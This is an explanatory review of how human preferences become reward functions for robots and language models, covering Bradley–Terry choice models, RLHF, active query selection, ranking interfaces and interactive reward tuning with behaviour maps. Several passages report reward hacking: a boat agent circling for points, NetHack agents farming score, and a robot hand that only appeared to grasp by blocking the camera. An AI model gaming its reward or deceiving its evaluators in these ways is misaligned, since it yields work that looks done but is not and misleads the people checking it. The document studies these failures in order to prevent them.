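# Interactive reward tuning and groupwise comparison: how people specify objectives for robots and language models

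## How does a person's choice become an objective for a machine?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by collecting their choices, rankings or other judgements, and in machine learning it is a way to set objectives. Engineers train many robots, game-playing programs and language models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical score for what it does and changes its behaviour to raise that score. Someone has to decide how to score behaviour, but people often cannot write down a rule even for behaviour they would recognise at a glance. Two recent methods try to make better use of people's ability to recognise what they want. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lets a person adjust a scoring formula while exploring a visual map of behaviours. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement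 Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets a person compare whole groups of behaviours with each other.

### A walker that should do the splits

Researchers call the program being trained the agent. It often practices by controlling a simulated two-legged figure, which Gymnasium's *Walker2D* documentation describes as a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. At each step the agent receives 17 numbers giving the height, angles and speeds of these parts (the state) and responds with six torques, one per hinge (the action). The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Running the policy produces a trajectory, a record of states and actions over time, which a person normally sees as a short video. In Walker2D, a trajectory lasts at most 1,000 steps by default, or eight simulated seconds.

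The reward function scores each step, and the sum of those scores over a trajectory is its return. Walker2D's default reward gives one point for each step the figure stays upright, adds its forward speed, and subtracts 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Training adjusts the policy only to increase the return, so with a different reward the same figure can learn something other than walking.

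To train the figure to do the splits, Shi and colleagues wrote a reward that is a weighted sum of four features: the angle between the thighs, how close the body is to the ground, how straight the legs are and how straight the torso is. When the two straightness features had most of the weight, the trained figure kept its body straight and fell over, even though all four features seem to be part of doing the splits.

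Shi and colleagues define the straightness terms as penalties for bending, so the maximum score on each is zero, and a figure standing with its legs together already reaches it on both. In the table below, the feature values for standing follow from the simulator's starting pose, while those for a clumsy attempt at the splits are invented for illustration.

| Weights (thigh angle, nearness to ground, legs, torso) | Standing straight: features 0, −0.25, 0, 0 | Clumsy splits: features 2, 0.6, −0.3, −0.5 |
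| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.96 |

Under the first set of weights, trying costs more than it earns.

### Rewards that look right

The best-known failure of this kind appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there to hit them repeatedly, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

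*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 such accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning. One concerns NetHack, a dungeon game in which the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return. Agents reach this goal so rarely that an agent rewarded only for achieving it learns nothing. Competitors in a 2021 challenge therefore commonly trained their agents on the game score, and many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The paper also covers today's large pretrained models and concludes that they have not removed the problem and can make it worse.

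*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it ranks behaviours in a different order from the true objective. A formula can correctly rank every behaviour its designer had in mind and still rank circling in a lagoon too high, and training favours whatever scores highest. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Pan and colleagues sorted such errors into misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. The failed splits are a case of misweighting, because reasonable features were badly balanced. The boat's reward had no term for what mattered, so reweighting its existing terms would not have fixed it.

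### Two routes to a reward

If the trouble is mostly misweighting, a person can supply the features and search only for the weights. In symbols,

r(s, a) = w · Φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, Φ the list of d features and w the list of weights. Shi and colleagues limit the length of w to at most 1. The limit costs little, because doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the ranking of trajectories as it was. This route needs few numbers, four in the case of the splits, and anyone can read the result. But someone has to think of the right features first.

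The other approach replaces the features with a neural network, called the reward model, which takes in states and actions and outputs a reward. Its designers fit it to human judgements about trajectories. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The network can represent preferences that nobody has a formula for. But it has thousands of parameters or more to fit, so it needs more judgements, and a person cannot inspect it to see what it has learned.

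A reward specified in advance can be combined with one learned from preferences. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward available before training, such as a hand-made weighted sum, and trains a network on preferences to predict only the correction to it. In the paper's simulated tasks, this worked better than learning the whole reward from preferences, which suggests that a rough formula carries useful information even when parts of it are wrong.

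### From a choice to a number

Judgements usually arrive as pairwise comparisons: the person watches two clips and picks the better one. To learn from the pick, a method needs some assumption about how choices depend on rewards. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If two trajectories have returns R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).

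If two trajectories have returns of 3 and 2, the model gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first when β = 1, and an 88% chance when β = 2. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better trajectory approaches 1. A person who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational, after the same formula in physics. Such a person is more likely to pick the better option, and makes more mistakes when the returns are close.

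Fitting a reward model uses the formula to infer rewards from people's choices. The network assigns a reward to every step of both clips, and the formula turns the two sums into a probability for each choice. Training lowers a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. In the second case, training raises the predicted return of the second clip and lowers that of the first. Because people compare whole clips, a single answer doesn't identify which moment was good. The model learns this only over many comparisons, as the moments common to preferred clips gain reward.

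The formula uses only the difference between returns, so clips with returns of 103 and 102 give the same 73% probability. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling both returns, so researchers can't tell from choices alone whether a person chooses reliably or the rewards are large. They settle this by convention, typically by rescaling the learned reward.

In the threshold model that Shi and colleagues describe, a user reports a preference only if the two returns differ by more than some amount ε, and otherwise reports a tie. With ε = 0.5, this user always prefers a return of 3 to a return of 2 and calls 3 and 2.8 equal. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational user, who always chooses and is sometimes wrong, a threshold user is never wrong about differences larger than ε but doesn't indicate which return is higher when the difference is smaller. Kompatscher and colleagues use a third variant, in which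 random noise shifts the person's impression of each trajectory before they compare them.

### Programs that stand in for people

Experimenters can also use these models of choice to simulate users. They fix a true reward, hide it from the method under test, and have a program answer the queries according to that reward. The program answers instantly, and the experimenters can use the true reward to measure how good the trained policy is, which they can't do with real people.

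Early studies mostly used a simulated user that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that this is unrealistic and built a simulated user with adjustable faults. It first discards a pair of clips if both have returns below a set level. If the returns nearly match, it answers that the clips are equally good. Otherwise it draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry formula with a chosen β, optionally giving more weight to the end of each clip, as a forgetful viewer might. It then flips that answer with a small probability, 10% in their "mistake" setting.

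Two leading methods of the time did fairly well when the simulated user answered correctly, but often did poorly when it gave wrong answers. Ties and skipped queries did not have this effect, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot, allowing them helped more than always picking a winner. Results that rest on a flawless simulated user are therefore best read as upper estimates. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the simulated user's faults as a test, adapting them to judgements of single clips.

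### The 2017 training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought these pieces together for deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, running three processes side by side.

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent trajectories and shows them to a person. The person marks one as better, calls a tie, or says that they cannot tell, in which case the system drops the pair.
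3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The reward model was an ensemble, with three networks in most experiments, each trained on a different random resampling of the answers. The reward was the average of their outputs. To choose questions, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the networks' predictions varied most. This is a simple form of active learning, in which an algorithm selects the queries likely to be most informative. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This assumption lowers the 73% in the earlier example to 71% and caps every predicted probability at 95%.

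On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task came close to training on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. The human results come from one run per task, while the simulated user's results are averaged over five, so small differences between the two are unreliable. The contractors also worked from written instructions, which means part of the objective was still specified by hand, in English. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the instructions were to favour movement to the right and to break ties by height.

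The more telling test used a task with no true reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers gave in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy used about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, and the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. That reward worked, but the team found the resulting backflip much less elegant. This comparison covers only one behaviour, judged by the people who built the method, though the videos are public.

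The loop could also fail. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had to extrapolate to situations that nobody had judged, and the policy moved toward those where its estimates were too high. In another task, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped, so the team added visual cues for depth.

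Later work changed much of the method but kept its central step. PEBBLE, one of the two methods Lee and colleagues tested, first has the agent practise varied movements without any reward, so that the earliest clips are worth comparing. It also rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) fit the same formula to pairs of clips and report that an effective reward model still often takes hundreds to thousands of comparisons.

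### Three complaints about pairs

The first complaint is that the method needs too many answers. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, because it only identifies the better of two clips. At three to five seconds each, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes. That is tolerable for a patient contractor training one robot behaviour, but much less so for a doctor, or for a game designer who wants to try ten behaviours in an afternoon. Leike, Martic and Legg, from the original team, wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the number of pairs would have to fall before the method suited real problems.

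The second complaint, made by both Shi and colleagues and Kompatscher and colleagues, is that the person cannot choose what to compare. The algorithm picks the pairs, so someone who can already see that a whole family of behaviours is hopeless must go on judging members of it. The algorithm can also choose badly; Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, picking pairs by disagreement did worse than picking them at random. A person might choose better, but this result does not show that.

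The third is that the person never sees an overview. They see two clips at a time and aren't shown what else the agent can do or which comparisons are already done. Someone teaching the agent to do the splits may compare twenty pairs of falls without seeing a near-perfect attempt in the same batch.

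## How did robots learn reward weights by asking questions?

Active learning can reduce the number of answers a method needs. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, choosing the questions is a geometric problem, because each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) develops this approach for a simulated car, and Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the details.

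### Cutting the space of weights

Each question shows a person two trajectories of the same car. The starting positions and the other car's movements are the same in both, so only the first car's driving differs. Five features describe that driving: how near the car comes to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and how near it comes to the other car. The program keeps a probability distribution over the five weights, called its belief. At the start, every weight vector of length at most 1 is equally likely.

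Suppose there are two features, speed and clearance from the other car, and that clip A is one unit faster while clip B leaves one unit more room. The difference between their feature totals is ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) = (1, −1), so the difference between their returns is w · ψ = w₁ − w₂. The possible weight vectors fill a disc of radius 1. If the person picks A and never makes mistakes, w₁ must be larger than w₂, so the answer rules out the half of the disc on the other side of the line w₁ = w₂.

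The next question should split the remaining half disc as evenly as possible. With a difference of (1, −2), the person would be deciding whether one unit of speed is worth two units of clearance. One answer would remove about 90% of the half disc, but the other would remove only 10%. With a difference of (1, 1), clip A is faster and has more clearance, and either answer removes half. Nothing so far has ruled out a person who prefers less clearance, so this question is useful even though its answer seems obvious.

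Real people do make mistakes, so the program lowers probabilities instead of deleting weights. It multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(w) / (1 + exp(−I w · ψ)),

where I is +1 if the person picked A and −1 if they picked B. When A wins the first question, this multiplies the probability of the weights (0.8, 0.2) by 0.65 and that of (0.2, 0.8) by 0.35. The program then rescales the belief so that it again adds up to 1.

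The probability that an answer strips away, before rescaling, is the removed volume. Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that maximises

min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] },

where E averages over the current belief. This is the volume that the less helpful of the two answers would remove. To find such a question, the program draws samples of w from the belief, and an optimiser adjusts the cars' starting positions and controls to create a new pair of trajectories.

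Finding the best whole sequence of questions would take far too much computation, so the program looks only one question ahead. Sadigh proves that, leaving aside errors from sampling and optimisation, this shortcut removes at least 95% as much volume as the best strategy if it can ask three times as many questions.

With a simulated user who made no mistakes, the method came closer to the true weights than both a version that did not optimise its questions and one that picked them from a fixed set. After 200 questions, the belief had converged near the true weights.

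Sadigh also tested the method on people, who each answered ten questions. For them, the program started from a reference distribution rather than from scratch. The participants tended to prefer driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. However, most had very similar learned weights, so the study does not show that the method can capture individual taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limits of the features and the simulator.

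### Questions that people cannot answer

People can't answer a question when the options are too close to tell apart, although a simulated user who never errs can. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but nobody could see the difference.

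They also prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical clips. Whatever their weights, a person would pick each clip half the time, so either answer halves the probability of every weight vector. This counts as removing half of the volume, but rescaling then restores the original belief. In practice, volume removal works because the optimiser tends to settle on some other question before it finds this one. The proof depends on the logistic formula above. Sadigh's thesis updates the belief with an approximation that takes less computation, min(1, exp(I w · ψ)), under which identical clips would remove nothing.

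Bıyık and colleagues replace removed volume with information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. For a question Q with answer q, it is

gain(Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w[ H(q | w, Q) ].

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(q | Q) is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. A question scores well if the program cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

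The table below compares the two rules for a belief that contains only two weight vectors, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each equally likely.

| Difference between clips A and B | Chance of picking A under each weight vector | Volume removal score | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), identical clips | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| (1, −1) | 65%, 35% | 0.5 | 0.06 bits |
| (5, −5) | 95%, 5% | 0.5 | 0.72 bits |

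Volume removal cannot distinguish between the three questions, while information gain scores the one with the most visible difference much higher. Information gain needs no extra term for how easy a question is to answer, because an answer that is mostly guesswork provides little information.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm, with 100 random sets of true weights. The robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

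Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a physical Fetch robot with a jointed arm. In each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they could not tell the clips apart when answering those questions, a difference that was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of the two simulations, they compared trajectories optimised for the weights learned with each rule and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

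That last result matters most, because easy questions help little unless they lead to better weights. But the groups were small, and the participants had first ranked the features in words to help them stay consistent. People who skip that step may give less consistent answers.

The same paper adds an "About Equal" answer, which becomes more likely as the two clips' returns get closer. At the paper's setting, a person would give this answer 46% of the time when the clips are equally good and 10% of the time when their returns differ by 3. In simulation, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, but the study with people did not include it. The paper also adds a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets how many bits of information each question must be expected to provide to justify the person's time, and the program stops once no question meets its minimum. This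 rule is optimal only relative to the minimums the designer chose.

The 2019 paper claimed that asking the most informative question each time comes provably close to the best sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) corrects this, saying that information gain has no such guarantee because it lacks a mathematical property called adaptive submodularity. Volume removal has the property, but the 2020 paper notes that its guarantee concerns the belief before rescaling and so provides little assurance about learning. The case for information gain therefore rests on experiments and on the model of choice. If people are less reliable than that model predicts, some questions it rates as easy will be hard.

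Researchers have kept using information gain to choose questions. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, offers it alongside volume removal and a rule for finding the best behaviour without necessarily learning all the weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses information gain to choose comparisons for training reward models.

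### Shorter waits and a head start

Carefully chosen questions take time to compute. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a post about work by Bıyık and Sadigh, reports that volume removal took, on average, from 79 seconds per question in a driving simulator to 189 seconds for a simulated swimmer. Generating ten questions at once cut the average to between four and six seconds per question and lets several people answer in parallel.

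But the program must choose all ten before it sees any answers, and the ten highest-scoring questions are often near copies of each other. Bıyık and Sadigh's best remedy was to collect a larger set of high-scoring questions, then repeatedly find the two most similar and drop the one with the lower score. This learned faster than taking the top ten. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) later used a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are informative and different from each other.

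Demonstrations can replace many of the early questions. In DemPref, the method from the 2020 paper, the person first steers the robot through the task. The program treats this demonstration as a noisy attempt to earn a high return, and raises the probability of weights under which it scores well. In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions gave the same accuracy as 30 questions alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with the robot arm. With the arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

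Fifteen people also trained a physical Fetch robot, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They preferred the method with questions and thought the robot did the task better when trained that way (both p < 0.05). But they did not rate that method as easier to use, though many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

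### Answers that say more than "this one"

A person's choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, even when the pair is well chosen. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) therefore adds questions about features to the comparisons. This sped up learning in simulation, and in a lab study of driving style it produced a reward closer to what the participants wanted.

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) directly compared several forms of answer. In its setup, a planner has already produced a set of good options, each scored on several objectives, and a person has to find the one they like best. The method only needs to learn enough about the person's utility (how much they value each option) to identify their favorite.

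It also drops the assumption that utility is a weighted sum and instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. The margin is narrow near options that the person has judged and wide elsewhere. The model can represent someone who cares a lot about a pay rise up to some salary and very little beyond it. After each answer, the program picks the option with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it might beat the best option so far. This favours options that look good and options about which little is known.

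Zintgraf and colleagues assume that more of each objective is always better, and they build this into the model in two ways. They start with an estimate of utility that rises linearly with each objective and weights them all equally. They also add invented comparisons in which each option beats an imaginary one that is worst on every objective and loses to one that is best on every objective. Both helped in simulation, but the linear estimate hurt performance if kept too long, so they removed it after five questions.

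The program introduces one new option per round, and the person can respond in one of four ways:

- **Pairwise comparison:** they compare the new option with the previous winner.
- **Ranking:** they insert it into an ordered list of everything seen so far.
- **Clustering:** they pick a single best option and sort the others into groups, such as good and bad.
- **Top-rank:** they rank the best few and leave the rest in one group.

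The model converts every response into pairs. Ranking eight options gives seven pairs of neighbours, which determine the full order. Sorting the eight into one best, three good and four bad gives 15 pairs between neighbouring groups, but no order within the groups.

With simulated users and five objectives, pairwise comparison found good options more slowly than the other methods, and its final option was worse. Ranking generally did best, though its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant when the answers were very noisy. Zintgraf and colleagues think pairwise comparison did worse because it reveals little about how the losing options relate to each other, which leaves the program with a poorer model for choosing what to show next. However, their charts show progress by round, not by time, and a person takes longer to place an option in a long list than to compare two.

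The study with people limited time instead. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants chose between job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of working from home. They followed a written description of a fictional person, whose utility formula the researchers knew, rather than their own taste. Each participant spent one minute each on pairwise comparison, ranking and clustering, in random order.

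In one minute, people answered about 15 pairwise questions, or eight to ten questions of either of the other two kinds. All three methods led to offers of similar utility, so ranking did not show the advantage it had in simulation. The test may have been too easy to reveal that advantage, since it involved only three attributes and one minute of questions.

The participants' opinions differed more. Most found the effort acceptable for every method, though slightly more found ranking too much work. People most often felt that the program understood their preferences when they used pairwise comparison. Even so, they preferred ranking for a decision-making tool, placing it first most often and last least often. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that ranking gives people more control and lets them see new offers beside old ones. Clustering was the least popular. The researchers had expected it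 to be the easiest and could not explain the result.

They then tried the tool with the city of Amsterdam, where traffic engineers test signal settings in a simulator. The team simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings and measured 11 objectives covering delays and queues for different directions and road users. After they removed every setting that another one matched or beat on all objectives, 75 remained. Two experts from the city searched these with pairwise comparison and with ranking and stopped when they were satisfied.

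| | Expert 1 (pairwise first) | Expert 2 (ranking first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time with pairwise | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time with ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts needed fewer rounds with ranking, and they preferred it because it made the settings easier to compare. The times don't show which method is faster, since each expert was slower with whichever came first. They chose the same setting with ranking but different ones with pairwise comparison. This could mean that ranking is more dependable, but with two people it could also be chance, and there was no true utility to check their choices against.

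### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A program that chooses questions by information gain asks about what is still uncertain, so it may keep showing clips that look no better than the early ones. In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Habibian and others suggesting that such questions, though easy to answer, can mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood them.

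*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CMA-ES-IG, an algorithm designed to address this problem. In each round, a person ranks a set of robot movements or gestures. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search that draws candidates from a cloud around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards those the person ranked highly. Later sets should therefore look more like what the person wants. Information gain (IG) favours candidates that are different enough to rank. Users found the algorithm more intuitive and easier to use than earlier ones on both physical and social robot tasks.

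A follow-up, *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026), reports that the algorithm also performs better than its alternatives when preferences have many dimensions, and tolerates noisy or inconsistent rankings. Non-experts preferred it for finding the behaviour they wanted.

Other recent studies also measure how people experience answering questions. *CRED* (2026) asked each participant only six questions per task, and recorded mental workload and ease of choice along with the accuracy of the learned reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the difficulty of working out what a question is about, which one DemPref participant had described. Some participants first read an explanation that names the feature the robot is unsure of, such as one concerning a nearby laptop. The study compares their answers with those of people who see only the clips.

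## How does interactive reward tuning work, and what did its test show?

Interactive reward tuning, which Shi and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in October 2024, lets the person choose what to look at next, whereas the program makes that choice in the methods above. The reward is still a weighted sum of named features, and the aim is still to find the weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) notes that people find tuning even four weights by hand surprisingly difficult. In interactive reward tuning, the person looks at a map on which every point is a behaviour, opens the regions that look promising and sees which weights produced the behaviours there.

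Shi and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Train one policy that takes the reward weights as an extra input, using weights drawn at random from a distribution p(w).
2. Draw a fresh set of weight vectors from p(w), run the policy with each and record the trajectories.
3. Measure how similar the trajectories are to each other, and place them on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together.
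4. Let the person explore the map and study the behaviours.
5. Narrow p(w) towards the weights behind the behaviours they liked, and return to step 2 until they have settled on one weight vector.
6. Train the policy further with those weights alone.

Training, which is slow, happens before and after the person's session. During the session, each round only runs an existing policy. The algorithm has no formula for the narrowing in step 5, so how far to narrow is a matter of judgement.

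### One policy for all weights

Ordinary training produces a policy for a single reward, so trying new weights means training again. A weight-conditioned policy, π(a | s, w), avoids this because its network uses both the state s and the weights w to choose an action a.

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train an animated humanoid and a two-legged robot to imitate recorded human movement. The reward has seven terms, such as upper-body accuracy and smoothness. For each practice episode, the program draws seven weights that add up to 1 and holds them fixed. The simulator returns seven separate scores, and a second network learns to predict the future total of each. The training algorithm then combines the seven using that episode's weights and adjusts the policy to raise the result. The policy also receives the weights as input, so it can learn to move differently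 depending on whether smoothness or accuracy counts for more.

This is harder to learn than a single behaviour. Training took about five days, and the policy improved more slowly than one with fixed, equal weights. But afterwards Alegre and colleagues could change the weights while the physical robot was moving, and they tuned a difficult double pirouette in about a day. *PCHC* (2026) applies the same idea to a humanoid robot, and *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a four-legged one, with one weight for moving and one for keeping the load in place.

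Shi and colleagues assume that this training produces a policy that behaves optimally for every preference a user might have, but in practice it may not. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) ran weight-conditioned policies in three games with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors each. They checked whether a higher weight on an objective went with a higher score on it, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (always the reverse) to 1 (always). In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the objective about dying but −0.66 for the one about corpses, so the agent tended to score worse on the corpse objective when its weight was higher. In a multiplayer battle game, the correlation for the objective about towers was close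 to zero (0.06).

With a policy like the one for Snake, every point on the map would still show something the policy really did, but the person would be wrong about the weights. Full training with the weights attached to a good behaviour might produce a different behaviour, so step 6 could train away the one they had chosen.

### Measuring which behaviours are alike

To draw the map, the program needs a distance between any two trajectories. Comparing them step by step works badly, because two figures can make the same movement at slightly different times. For example, if one figure's thigh angle over five steps is 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and another's is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, the step-by-step differences add up to 2, even though the second figure makes the same movement one step earlier.

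Dynamic time warping stretches the two recordings to fit each other before comparing them. It pairs each moment in one with at least one moment in the other, under two rules: the beginnings and ends must match, and the pairing may never go backwards in time. In the example, both of the first figure's opening zeros can pair with the other's single zero, after which everything lines up and the distance is 0. To find the cheapest pairing, the program fills in a table in which the entry for moment i of one trajectory and moment j of the other is

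D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) },

where d(i, j) is the difference between the two states at those moments. The last entry is the distance. For two trajectories of 1,000 steps, the table has a million entries, and 200 trajectories make 19,900 pairs. Shi and colleagues cite a faster version that approximates the answer.

They apply dynamic time warping to the agent's full observations. For the walker, these include speeds as well as angles, so a fast and a slow version of the same movement still differ somewhat. But the distance does not depend on what the person wants. A clean split and one that ends with the walker falling over are alike for most of their length, so the distance between them may well be small.

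### Drawing the map

Shi and colleagues turn the distances into a map with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which many sciences use to plot complicated data, though they say other methods would also work. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) describe in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, the method converts each item's distances to all the others into shares of a total, using a bell-shaped curve that gives nearer items larger shares. If a trajectory has three others at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the curve has a width of 1, each share is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so the shares are 82%, 18% and 0.05%. The program sets the width separately for each item, so that items in crowded and sparse regions have about the same effective number of neighbours.

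It then places the points on a plane, computes shares from their positions, and keeps moving the points to match the two sets of shares as closely as it can. On the plane, the shares fall off more gently with distance d, in proportion to 1/(1 + d²), so moderately different items can sit well apart instead of crowding together.

Neighbours on such a map are usually neighbours in the data, but larger distances on the map are less reliable. The share is almost zero at a distance of 4 and would also be almost zero at 40, so the method does little to distinguish the two. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that t-SNE is among the best methods for identifying clusters, but that analysts commonly make the mistake of reading meaning into the gaps between them.

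Even the clusters can be misleading. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clear-cut t-SNE map could also have come from data with hardly any clusters, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged. Adding 100 in the example above turns the distances 1, 2 and 4 into 10.05, 10.20 and 10.77. The three trajectories are now almost equally far away, yet their shares are still 82%, 18% and 0.05%. Bergam and colleagues also found that points far from all the others often end up inside a cluster on the map. In reward tuning, one unusually good behaviour could therefore go unnoticed in a cluster of mediocre ones. Users have to look inside the clusters to find it, and most of the interface is designed to help them do so.

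### Overview first

The interface follows a principle from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Someone looking for a flat online does much the same when they start with a map of the city, zoom in on a district, hide flats above a certain rent and click on one address. Shneiderman called the principle only a starting point for designers.

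Shi and colleagues provide two linked windows. In the Embedding View, which holds the map, the user drags the mouse over points to select behaviours, and a chart in the other window shows their weights. The chart has one vertical axis per weight, running from 0 to 1, and each behaviour is a line that crosses each axis at its value for that weight. In one example, a user tuning a backflip selects behaviours whose lines all cross the first axis near the bottom and the fourth near the top. Among these behaviours, those with a higher second weight have a lower third weight.

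The Sample View shows a few videos from the selection. Charts beside them show the states, actions and rewards over time, each as a band that covers all the selected behaviours. If a band is narrow, the behaviours are nearly the same and a few videos can stand for the whole selection, but a wide band means the user should look further. The user can also filter behaviours by their values at a given moment.

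When the user selects a single behaviour, the bands become lines. The user can then mark a stretch of time to see still images from it, with bars showing the action and reward at each. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) treats such inspection as a separate stage before giving feedback.

### Finding the splits

The main worked example is the walker that should do the splits. Shi and colleagues trained the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on these four terms:

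- **Thigh angle:** r₁ = |left thigh angle − right thigh angle|
- **Nearness to the ground:** r₂ = 1 − (torso height − 0.4 · sin(torso angle))
- **Straight legs:** r₃ = −|right knee angle|/2 − |left knee angle|/2
- **Straight torso:** r₄ = −|torso angle|

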